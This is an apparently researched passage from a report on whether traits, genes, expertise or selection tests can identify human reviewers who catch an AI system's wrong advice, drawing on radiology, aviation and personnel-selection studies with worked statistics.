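*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to judge an AI system's output in a writing task. It also measured actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own view. Surprisingly, people who scored higher on this trait were worse at finding errors. The odds of a correct judgment fell by 28% for each additional point on the scale, so someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 63% of the time with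 a score one point higher. Open-minded people may be readier to see merit in whatever the AI proposes, though this is a guess. "Thinking style" covers several traits, and they don't all predict accuracy in the same direction.

Need for cognition is the best supported of the questionnaires so far. Several research groups have found that people who score higher on it accept less wrong advice, which is plausible because it measures a preference for thinking. However, the recent experiments used short reasoning problems, and this preference may have less effect when reviewers handle a hundred similar benefits files a week.

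### Personality and mental ability

The largest correlations in this area come from research on automation rather than AI. Brady and colleagues did a meta-analysis to find out which aptitudes the Air Force should look for as more of its jobs involved working with automated systems. The meta-analysis combined the results of earlier studies, giving larger studies more weight. Many of the studies used simulators, such as simulated missions with several drones.

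The meta-analysis covered performance at three activities: doing a task with the help of automation, monitoring (watching for rare events over a long period) and doing several tasks at once. The table gives the average correlations for measures reported for at least two of these activities.

| Measure | Tasks with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
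| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | .40 | .42 |
| Attentional control (self-reported) | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

Spatial ability, such as being able to rotate a shape in one's head, had the highest correlation (.52) with how well people performed when working with automation. This makes sense if the job is to follow drones on a map. It is much less clear why spatial ability would help someone check a benefits decision, and the correlation could easily be near zero for that task.

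Conscientiousness has the highest correlation of the personality traits, at .26, but its 95% confidence interval runs from .08 to .42, so a test of it could be nearly useless for selection or could predict about as well as working memory. The average correlation for extraversion is close to zero, with an interval from −.44 to .36. The few available studies of extraversion disagree so much that they are compatible with a substantial relation in either direction. Brady and colleagues describe their personality results as a summary of a young field, for use in planning further research.

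The correlation for conscientiousness also changes sign, from positive for monitoring to slightly negative for multitasking. Every study of multitasking found a negative correlation. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may insist on doing tasks themselves and checking every detail, which slows them down when there is a lot to do. In one experiment they cite, conscientious people under a heavy workload relied less on automation, were less accurate and missed more tasks. An official who reads every page may catch more of the AI's errors but be unsuited to a job with sixty files a day.

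Many of the studies also used very short personality questionnaires, some with only ten questions for all five major traits, and often did not report their reliability. Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are, so longer questionnaires might yield stronger ones. One result seems to have the wrong sign. The report gives a positive correlation of .31 between proneness to boredom and performance with automation, but attributes it to the difficulty of maintaining attention during long periods of monitoring, which would make sense only if easily bored people did worse.

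The bigger difficulty is that the outcome, "performance with automation", also reflects skills that would help just as much without the automation. A person with a good working memory can keep track of more drones, whether or not she notices a wrong recommendation. The meta-analysis has no separate estimate for accepting wrong advice, so its .43 for working memory is closer to a correlation with assisted performance than to one with the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is not evidence that working memory protects against automation bias to that degree.

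In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems, and their skill at answering questions did not predict their skill at using the AI. Strong teams tended to ignore help they needed, weak teams tended to give up right answers, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. This suggests that a test of general ability won't identify the people who know when to accept AI advice. The result is compatible with Berger and colleagues' finding that people who do well alone usually also do well with advice, because a strong team can ignore some useful help and still score highly.

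That study also shows how much a person's apparent resistance depends on the situation. Among all cases where teams had started with the right answer, the AI misled them in only 1.7%, but this rose to more than 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

### Monitoring tests for aviation

Aviation has long selected people by aptitude, and monitoring matters more there as systems take over the routine work. But monitoring mostly resembles one part of reviewing. An operator watching an automated system has to notice problems that trigger no alarm, so her typical mistake is an omission error, like missing the letter about the lost wage. A monitoring test may reveal less about commission errors.

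If an employer is mostly worried about omission errors, the monitoring column in the table above is more relevant. Fluid intelligence ranks first there, at .40. People who deal with stress by working on the problem also did better at monitoring (.34), while those who try to ignore the problem did worse (−.33).

Brady and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Eschen and colleagues tested people on highly automated aviation tasks in a simulator. People who scored high on openness to actions, roughly a liking for trying new things, reacted more slowly and made more mistakes. This is surprising because employers often regard openness as a good quality in a recruit. Brady and colleagues suggest that people with high openness prefer to reflect, which could make it harder to stay alert.

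They recommend more research on using monitoring and multitasking tests for selection. These tests measure the behaviour directly, whereas a personality test relies on a trait predicting a state such as boredom, and on that state predicting missed problems. Either prediction can fail, and a trait that predicts boredom in a simulator may not do so in an office. A monitoring test still has to resemble the job, though. Someone who can watch a radar screen for an hour has shown that she can stay alert, but she may not know which income counts towards a family's aid.

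### Can a gene identify people who resist wrong advice?

Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) looked for a genetic explanation in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. To check a recommendation under time pressure, a person has to keep several pieces of information in working memory and update them quickly. Working memory depends on the front part of the brain, where the chemical messengers dopamine and norepinephrine affect how well it functions. The DBH gene controls an enzyme that turns dopamine into norepinephrine. The researchers therefore expected people whose variants produce little enzyme activity, leaving relatively more dopamine, to be better at catching wrong advice.

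The researchers tested the DNA of 795 people for two variants of the gene and chose 100 for the experiment. Fifty had the combination linked to the lowest enzyme activity, and fifty had the one linked to the highest. They excluded people with mixed combinations.

The task was a simulated military command. Participants saw a map with enemy and friendly units and had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the right artillery unit to engage it. They first did this alone, then with an aid that was always right, and then with one that was right 80% of the time. They could click a button to see the distances behind each recommendation before deciding. In the last condition, each person made 200 decisions, 40 of them with wrong advice. The percentages of correct decisions were as follows:

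| Group | Without the aid | Right advice from the 80% aid | Wrong advice from the 80% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enzyme activity | 83.9 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| High enzyme activity | 82.5 | 90.6 | 75.4 |

An employer would hope to see this pattern. The groups did about equally well alone and with correct advice, so the low-activity group was neither much better at the task nor more inclined to reject everything. The difference of 11 percentage points, or four to five more correct decisions out of 40, appeared only when the advice was wrong. The low-activity group checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often as the other group but checked correct ones about equally rarely, so they must have noticed that something was wrong before checking.

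People in this group also reported less trust in the 80% aid, and across all participants, those who trusted the aid less checked it more (correlation −.64). However, participants rated their trust after using the aid, so the correlation reflects how people felt about the system after catching its errors. It doesn't show that a trust questionnaire at a job interview would predict who checks.

Comparing only extreme groups makes the gene look more useful for selection than it is, because it leaves out the people in the middle, who would have weakened the correlation. The design is still a sensible way to test whether a relation exists, since the difference should be largest between the extremes. Brady and colleagues make the same criticism of video game research, where comparisons between heavy players and people who never play led to claims about mental ability that later studies of the whole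 range did not support.

A rough calculation shows how much leaving people out can inflate the correlation. Among the 100 participants, genetic group accounts for about 12% of the variance in accuracy on wrong advice, a correlation of about 0.35. If all 795 people had taken part, the other 695 might have had mixed combinations and an average accuracy halfway between the two groups. The difference between the extremes would still be 11 points, but only about one person in eight would belong to an extreme group. The correlation would then fall to about 0.13, or less than 2% of the variance. If accuracy among the people in the middle also varied with their genetic variants, the correlation would be somewhere between 0.13 and 0.35.

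An employer would have to consider all 795, so the lower figures are closer to what a genetic test could offer, whether or not the law would allow one. The study gives no direct evidence about most applicants because it did not include people like them.

The estimate of 11 points is uncertain too. A study with fifty people per group can easily overstate a difference, and the participants were between 18 and 28. The researchers also didn't measure working memory, so they couldn't check the explanation that had led them to the gene. If working memory is the cause, an employer could test it directly. Parasuraman and colleagues asked for replication, preferably in larger samples, before anyone drew firm conclusions about using genes to select people. They also noted that COMT, another gene that researchers had linked to working memory through dopamine, had shown only weak and inconsistent associations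 in meta-analyses.

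## Are experts and experienced staff safer reviewers?

Employers who want someone to catch an AI's mistakes may look for an expert, but "expert" can mean several things that don't always go together. In the benefits office, one official has twenty years of service, mostly spent on pensions. Another specialises in the income of self-employed people. A third joined only two years ago but gets more amounts right than anyone else when she works without help, and a fourth has used AI tools every day since university. An office that asks for "experience" has to decide which of these it means.

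Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can look up doctors' specialties and years of practice and check their answers against a later diagnosis or a panel of specialists.

### A study of 140 radiologists

Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study by researchers at the school, MIT and Stanford. Earlier research had mostly looked at AI's average effect on doctors, while this study examined how the effect differs from one doctor to another and whether anything predicts the difference.

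The study covered 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 chest X-ray tasks, such as detecting a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. For each task, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the finding was present. The researchers compared this with the average answer of five senior chest specialists, so a radiologist who answered 70 when the specialists averaged 95 had an error of 25 points. Of the radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, 30 with the AI's probabilities on the screen and 30 without. The other 33 each read 60 cases both with and without the AI, with two weeks between sessions.

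The researchers measured the effect of assistance as a drop in error, so positive numbers mean AI helped. Across all tasks, the effect ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, after a correction that pulls extreme results towards the average to allow for luck. These numbers are small partly because many of the findings are rare and easy to rule out. Even without AI, the radiologists' errors only ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from −8.9 to +5.6 points.

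The researchers then tried to predict who would benefit, using three characteristics from a survey that 136 of the radiologists completed. These were having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, and having used AI tools before. To see how much there was to predict, they first split the radiologists into two halves by measured benefit, which an employer could not know in advance. The half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36, a gap of 0.83.

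The three characteristics fell far short of this. The researchers fitted a model to half of the radiologists, used it to predict the effect for the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists with a higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points, and those with a lower predicted benefit improved by 0.09. None of the three characteristics predicted the benefit on its own either.

Experience may still matter. If the two groups' estimates are independent, the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.4 points in the expected direction, or half of what perfect foresight would achieve. But employers would have little basis for using these characteristics to decide who should work with AI.

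Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the effect either, but it did strongly predict accuracy with AI. When the researchers grouped radiologists' results by unaided error, the average error with AI rose steadily from about 8 points in the best group to about 15 in the worst. The relation also held for 12 of the 15 individual tasks.

### Why weaker reviewers can seem to gain more than they do

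The result on unaided skill depends on a precaution called split sampling. Suppose that, over the long run, two officials each get 70% of files right alone and 80% with AI, a gain of 10 points. In a trial, each first checks 30 files alone. One is unlucky and gets 18 right (60%), while the other is lucky and gets 24 right (80%). Both then score 80% with AI. The first seems to have gained 20 points and the second nothing, so the office wrongly concludes that AI helps its weaker staff, when the two are equally skilled.

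This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad score is partly bad luck, and luck tends not to repeat, so the next score is usually better whether or not anything has changed. In symbols, let u* be a person's true error without AI, a* the true error with AI, and e the luck in the measured error without AI. If researchers use the measured error to predict the measured gain, the slope they get is:

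slope = [Cov(u* − a*, u*) + Var(e)] / [Var(u*) + Var(e)]

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise together. Luck appears in the top line because the same unlucky answers increase both the unaided error and the apparent gain. If everyone truly gains the same amount, the covariance is zero and the slope should be zero too, but if luck accounts for a quarter of the variance in the measured errors, the slope is 0.25 instead.

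Split sampling measures skill on one set of cases and the gain on another. In the example, the office could rank its officials on the first 15 files and calculate their gains from the other 15, so bad luck that lowered an official's rank would not also inflate the gain. The Harvard researchers made fuller use of their data by leaving out one case at a time and measuring skill on all the others. This removes luck from the numerator of the slope formula. Luck in the denominator still makes the slope too flat, so they corrected for that separately.

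With split sampling, the slope was positive but not statistically significant, so weaker radiologists may gain slightly more from AI, but the data don't establish it. Without split sampling, the slope was 0.36 and highly significant, which would have suggested that they gain much more. A benefits office that compares its officials' scores before and after introducing an AI system could easily overestimate its weaker officials' gains in the same way.

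### Skill is not the same as resistance

The Harvard study gives employers a good reason to choose skilled people if what they want is assisted performance. When AI changes people's accuracy by amounts that have little to do with their skill, those who start ahead mostly stay ahead. But this doesn't show that skilled people are better at resisting wrong advice, because the effect of assistance combines what a person gains from right advice with what she loses to wrong advice. Rearranging the formula from Berger and colleagues makes this clear:

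P − pH = (1 − pH)·pA·HR − pH(1 − pA)·FAR

The first part is the share of cases where the person swaps a wrong answer for the AI's right one. The second is the share where she gives up a right answer for a wrong one. Here are two invented officials who work with a system that is right 80% of the time:

| Official | Right alone | HR | FAR | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers given up per 1,000 cases | Right with AI |
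|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 128 | 32 | 0.896 |
| Less skilled | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 192 | 98 | 0.794 |

Both officials gain between nine and ten percentage points from AI assistance. The less skilled official accepts wrong advice far more often, but she makes up for it because she has more errors for the AI to correct. A study that measured only the effect of assistance would find almost no difference between them.

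The more skilled official could also be the better choice without being more resistant than her colleague. With a FAR of 0.7, she would be right 82% of the time with AI, compared with 79% for her colleague. An employer therefore can't conclude that skilled people are more resistant just because they do better with AI.

Wrong predictions misled the radiologists as a group. When the AI's own error was below 20 points, its help reduced their error by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, it increased their error by almost 17. Overestimates hurt accuracy more than underestimates of the same size. The researchers warn that cases where the AI goes badly wrong may differ in other ways. This part of their analysis also pools all the radiologists, so it doesn't show whether the better ones were harder to mislead. Since the researchers found no reliable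 predictor of how a radiologist responds to the AI, they recommend measuring each one's response directly.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

An earlier experiment focused on wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. Radiologists sort these into standard categories, called BI-RADS, that guide the patient's next steps. The screen showed a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

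The researchers grouped the radiologists by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average time each group had spent reading mammograms.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
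| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled every group. Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists judged five or six correctly, and the inexperienced ones two or three. When the suggestion was right, the groups were almost equally accurate, so testing them only with correct suggestions would have given an employer no reason to prefer the very experienced radiologists.

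The inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers think this lack of confidence may have made the radiologists easier to mislead. If so, experience helps partly by giving people the confidence to disagree with the AI.

The extra eight months of experience between the first two groups made little difference to accuracy on wrong suggestions. Accuracy improved more with about ten further years, but only five people had that much experience. The kind of experience also matters. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the veterans' average experience as more than 15 years, presumably because it includes their other work. A benefits official with fifteen years of service may likewise have spent only a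 few of them on the kind of claim she now reviews.

This experiment and the Harvard study measured different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Dratsch and colleagues measured how often people were right when the advice was wrong. The Harvard researchers measured how much AI changed people's accuracy across all its advice, most of which was fairly good. People can differ greatly on the first measure and hardly at all on the second, as the two invented officials show.

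The mammography experiment also had no unaided readings, so it can't show how much accuracy each group lost. Suppose the veterans would have got 80% of those 12 mammograms right on their own and the inexperienced radiologists 50%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered the veterans' accuracy by about 35 points and the others' by about 30. The veterans would still be the safer choice, but their advantage would come from knowing more about mammograms rather than from being more resistant to automation bias. The experiment compared near-beginners with veterans, whereas the Harvard study divided its radiologists at six years of experience.

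The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the mammography figures don't apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and was wrong in 30% of the cases that counted.

In a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

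The three groups performed almost identically without the AI, so greater unaided skill can't easily explain why the veterans did better with it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that experience itself can make reviewers more resistant to automation bias. But there were only nine readers, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change a whole group's result.

Research on skin disease has produced similar findings about expertise in general. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training trusted an AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while incorrect assistance did not mislead primary care providers. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment. Experts'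 resistance may therefore depend on when they see the advice.

### Older computer aids and the best readers

Twenty years ago, when hospitals began to use computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, researchers were already worried that it could mislead experts. CAD software marks areas that might contain cancer, and the reader decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. A British trial gave a CAD tool to 30 radiologists and 20 less qualified readers. One hope was that a less qualified reader using the tool could replace a radiologist as the second person to check each mammogram.

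Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up with a set of 60 cases that included 30 cancers. The tool had failed to mark 20 of the cancers correctly. Twenty readers who used it caught 52% of the cancers, significantly fewer than a separate group of 19 who read the same cases without it. The difference was largest for the cancers the tool had missed. The researchers didn't assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprising results.

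*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which every reader had seen the same 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection. The trial had found no significant effect on average, but the reanalysis suggested that this average combined two opposite effects. With the tool, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

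If this is right, an employer who picks the best unaided readers may be picking those whom the aid harms most. But the result may partly reflect regression to the mean. The researchers ranked the readers by their performance without CAD, then used the same readings as the baseline for the effect of CAD. Some of the top six were probably lucky in those readings and would have done worse the next time even without CAD. The loss was about 13 of 90 decisions (six readers with 15 cancers each), so a modest amount of luck would account for much of it.

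Povyakalo and colleagues rejected this objection because readers' overall ability did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they caught unaided. But the p-value was 0.08, which is weak grounds for ruling the problem out. They also chose the cutoffs between better and weaker readers, and between easier and harder cancers, after looking at the results. Split sampling would have been a better safeguard. The history is still a useful warning that a tool can make good readers worse, but poor evidence that good readers are the most at risk.

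The older finding about missed cancers has held up better. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study in which ten readers used a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently with AI. On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, however, readers were right more often with the AI than without it.

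In the aneurysm study, experienced reviewers resisted an AI that reported too much, which protects against commission errors. The study offers employers little evidence about omission errors, where the AI gives reviewers no prompt to disagree with.

### Specialists and senior generalists

Job titles often combine seniority with specialism, but a few recent studies help to separate them. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), doctors made treatment decisions about stroke patients with and without help from a system built on language models. The system multiplied the odds of a right decision by 3.96 for junior doctors who weren't stroke specialists and by 3.22 for senior non-specialists. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap heavily, so seniority made little clear difference to how much non-specialists benefited. For expert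 specialists, the benefit wasn't statistically significant, probably because they were already right most of the time.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) similarly found that suggestions from a language model improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not specialists'. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement.

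Regression to the mean doesn't explain these differences, because the researchers grouped doctors by job, not by their scores in the experiment. It is less clear why specialism mattered here but not in the Harvard study. One likely reason is that radiologists without a chest specialism still know how to read a chest X-ray, whereas a doctor from another field may know little about treating strokes. The official who has spent twenty years on pensions is more like the doctor from another field, so her seniority doesn't guarantee that she can spot a wrong amount of family aid.

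The people who gain the most from AI may also be the ones it misleads most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), on finding collapsed lungs, makes this point about junior doctors by comparing a study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI to the mammography experiment, in which the least experienced were the most easily misled. An office that gives its AI system to new recruits because they benefit most should therefore expect them to accept more of its errors too. In the paper's own data, though, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can still need the help.

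### Does it help to know about AI?

Familiarity with AI is the remaining kind of expertise. In the Harvard study, radiologists who had used AI tools before benefited no more than those who hadn't. This measure of experience was crude, because the survey recorded only whether they had used such tools, not how much they had learned from them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

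The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all the loss came from the three patients whose recommendations contained errors, scores fell by about 28 points on each of those patients. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

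Even a fairly long course doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the damage. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added nudge on 72 physicians trained in AI.

Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* found no link between teams' skill at quiz questions and their skill at using AI. Its 23 experienced players played 24 matches with a choice of 16 AI systems, but they formed only nine teams. With so few teams, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

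The study does suggest how expertise might hinder reviewers. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI systems gave the same answer, the team rejected the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially likely to do this, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in their first judgment.

Practice with particular AI systems seemed to help more than general knowledge of the subject. When the two systems disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end. Unlike most benefits officials, however, quiz players soon find out whether an answer was right.

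## How much would screening by traits improve a group of reviewers?

Most known correlations between traits and resistance to wrong AI advice are small. Attitudes towards AI, for example, correlate at roughly 0.1 to 0.15 with how well people check an AI's output. Suppose the benefits office finds a somewhat better questionnaire, whose scores correlate at 0.2 with the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches. The office can then calculate how much it would gain by choosing the highest-scoring candidates.

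### The gain from choosing high scorers

If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, the average gain over choosing by lottery is:

gain = r × φ(z) / s

Here r is the predictive validity of the test and s is the selection ratio, the share of candidates the office chooses. The cutoff z is the lowest test score that gets a candidate chosen, measured in standard deviations from the average, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The gain is measured in standard deviations of job performance.

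The fraction φ(z)/s is the average test score of the chosen candidates, in standard deviations above the mean. For the top half, z is 0 and the curve's height, φ(z), is 0.40, so the average score is 0.80. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is, on average, only r standard deviations above average at work. With r = 0.2, the top half performs 0.16 standard deviations better than a group chosen by lottery. For the top tenth, z is 1.28, the average score is 1.75 and the gain is 0.35.

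Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the AI's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows how many points selection would add to that average.

| Correlation | Choosing the top half | Choosing the top quarter | Choosing the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 16.0 | 25.4 | 35.1 |

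With the questionnaire, the top-scoring half would catch about 53% of the errors instead of 50%. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, but testing more candidates per post helps less. An office with ten candidates per post gains only 2.2 times as much as an office with two, although it has to test five times as many people.

### How often the test picks the wrong people

An average gain can hide many mistakes about individuals. If the office chooses the top half on the test, the share of those people who are also in the better half at the job is:

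share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With no correlation, a plot of job performance against test scores is a round cloud, and half of the high scorers perform below the median at work. A correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal, so fewer people are high on one measure and low on the other. The arcsine term, with the angle in radians, is the resulting increase in the share of high scorers who perform above the median. That share is 56% at r = 0.2 and 63% at r = 0.4.

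Suppose the office needs twenty reviewers and has forty candidates. With a correlation of 0.2, the test would select about eleven of the twenty better candidates and reject the other nine. A lottery would select about ten of them, so the test improves on it by about one person.

Luck can easily hide such a small improvement. If one office picks the ten highest scorers on this test from forty candidates and a similar office picks ten by lottery, the first will have the better group only about seven times in ten. So a manager who introduces the test can't conclude that it doesn't work if the group doesn't improve, or attribute much of a large improvement to it.

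### When a small gain is worth having

A cheap test can still save more than it costs. Suppose the twenty reviewers handle 100,000 recommendations a year, of which 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers chosen without the test would catch 2,500 of these, and choosing them with it would raise the catch rate by 3.2 percentage points, or 160 errors. If each missed error costs a family or the office €300, the test would save €48,000 a year. Testing all forty candidates at €50 each would cost €2,000, and the benefit would last as long as the reviewers stay.

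This assumes that the chosen reviewers are better at telling right advice from wrong. If they are just more cautious, they will also reject more of the 95,000 correct recommendations. An increase of one percentage point in wrongful rejections would mean 950 needless corrections a year, or about six for every extra error caught.

The gain also depends on how many officials the office can turn away. If it needs 36 of its 40 officials as reviewers, a test with a correlation of 0.2 adds only 0.8 percentage points. If it needs all 40, the gain is zero, however good the test is. If the officials one department rejects go on to review AI decisions in another, the organisation's average reviewer is no better than before, although the organisation may still benefit if the better reviewers get the cases where errors do the most harm.

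### Why published correlations are poor guides

All of these figures depend on r, which an office would usually have to take from published research. Several problems can make a published correlation higher or lower than the one the office would get.

Measurement error lowers correlations by a predictable factor:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose a trait truly correlates at 0.4 with the share of errors people catch, and the questionnaire that measures it has a reliability of 0.8. A researcher scores each participant on only four wrong recommendations, as Beck and colleagues did in their study of attitudes. If people's true catch rates vary as in the example above, that score has a reliability of about 0.43, and the observed correlation will be about 0.23. Over hundreds of files at work, the effect of luck on each reviewer's catch rate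 mostly averages out, but the questionnaire's error remains, so the office can expect a correlation of about 0.36.

Range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from each other than the applicants do, also lowers correlations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is only 60% of that among all applicants. A test that correlates at 0.4 with performance among applicants would then correlate at only about 0.25 among staff. If the employer instead hires by another method that correlates at 0.5 or less with the test, the standard deviation usually stays above 90% of its original size, and the correlation barely changes.

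By contrast, trying many predictors on one sample tends to make the published correlations too high. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), an experiment on when people follow AI advice, tested whether gender, age and the five major personality traits were related to reliance. Reliance was lower among older people (p = 0.017) and people more open to experience (p = 0.035). But if none of the five personality traits had any real effect, at least one would still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 in about 23% of such studies, assuming the tests are independent. An office that selected reviewers for openness because of this result would probably find a weaker correlation than the study did, and perhaps none.

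The same problem can affect a meta-analysis when researchers mainly publish the correlations that look interesting. Many of the automation experiments that Brady and colleagues pooled for the US Air Force did not report correlations with personality, because it wasn't their main topic. Brady and colleagues calculated some of the missing correlations from other statistics and got others from the original researchers, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

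Volunteers also differ from staff. Online participants probably vary more in effort and in their views of AI than the applicants for a single post, and a wider spread makes correlations larger. The participants may also not know the subject. Raees and Papangelis warn in their review that experiments with unrealistic tasks and inexperienced people may not measure reliance properly, and that results often don't carry over from one field to another.

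Some of these problems make published correlations too low and others make them too high, so an office can't apply a standard correction. It could instead test its own applicants, ignore the scores when selecting reviewers, and compare the scores with performance a year later. That takes a lot of people, because with forty reviewers a true correlation of 0.2 could easily come out as zero or as 0.5.

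### How well do selection tests work in other jobs?

Research on hiring in general provides a benchmark. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised how well different methods predict overall job performance, and its figures became the standard reference. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets revised estimates beside them. The table also shows the range that would include about 80% of settings, and the gain from choosing the top half under the revised estimate.

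| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range across settings | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 | 0.34 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 | 0.32 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .21 | .02 to .40 | 0.17 |
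| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 | 0.06 |

The selection methods closest to a particular job predict job performance best on average. These include structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, and work sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the job. General traits predict performance less well, and years of experience barely predict it. Personality questionnaires predict it slightly better when they ask how people behave at work rather than in general. For conscientiousness, this raises the correlation with job performance from .21 to .25.

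A correlation of 0.2 for a trait would be normal in personnel research, and 0.4 would put a questionnaire among the best methods available. Combining methods can produce higher correlations. Sackett and colleagues calculated 0.61 for a combination of six methods, and 0.56 when they left out cognitive ability.

However, the outcome in most of this research is a supervisor's rating. The supervisor at the benefits office sees how many files an official completes but rarely sees errors that nobody caught, so she may give a high rating to someone who approves everything. The estimates in the table therefore don't show how well any method would predict resistance to automation bias.

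Sackett and colleagues also distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, and typical performance, which is what they do over a longer period. They expect cognitive ability to be less closely related to typical performance than to maximum performance, because effort matters more in typical performance. Someone who checks an AI carefully during a half-hour experiment might stop checking after a month of mostly correct recommendations.

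### The dispute over the lower estimates

The revised estimates are lower mainly because Sackett and colleagues reject earlier corrections for range restriction. Previous meta-analysts had usually based the size of the correction on studies of applicants, where employers had often used the test to choose people. They then applied it to all studies, although about 80% tested existing staff, whom employers had hired in other ways. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction is usually small in studies of existing staff, so the correction made the tests look better than they were. They made no correction when they lacked the information to make a sound one.

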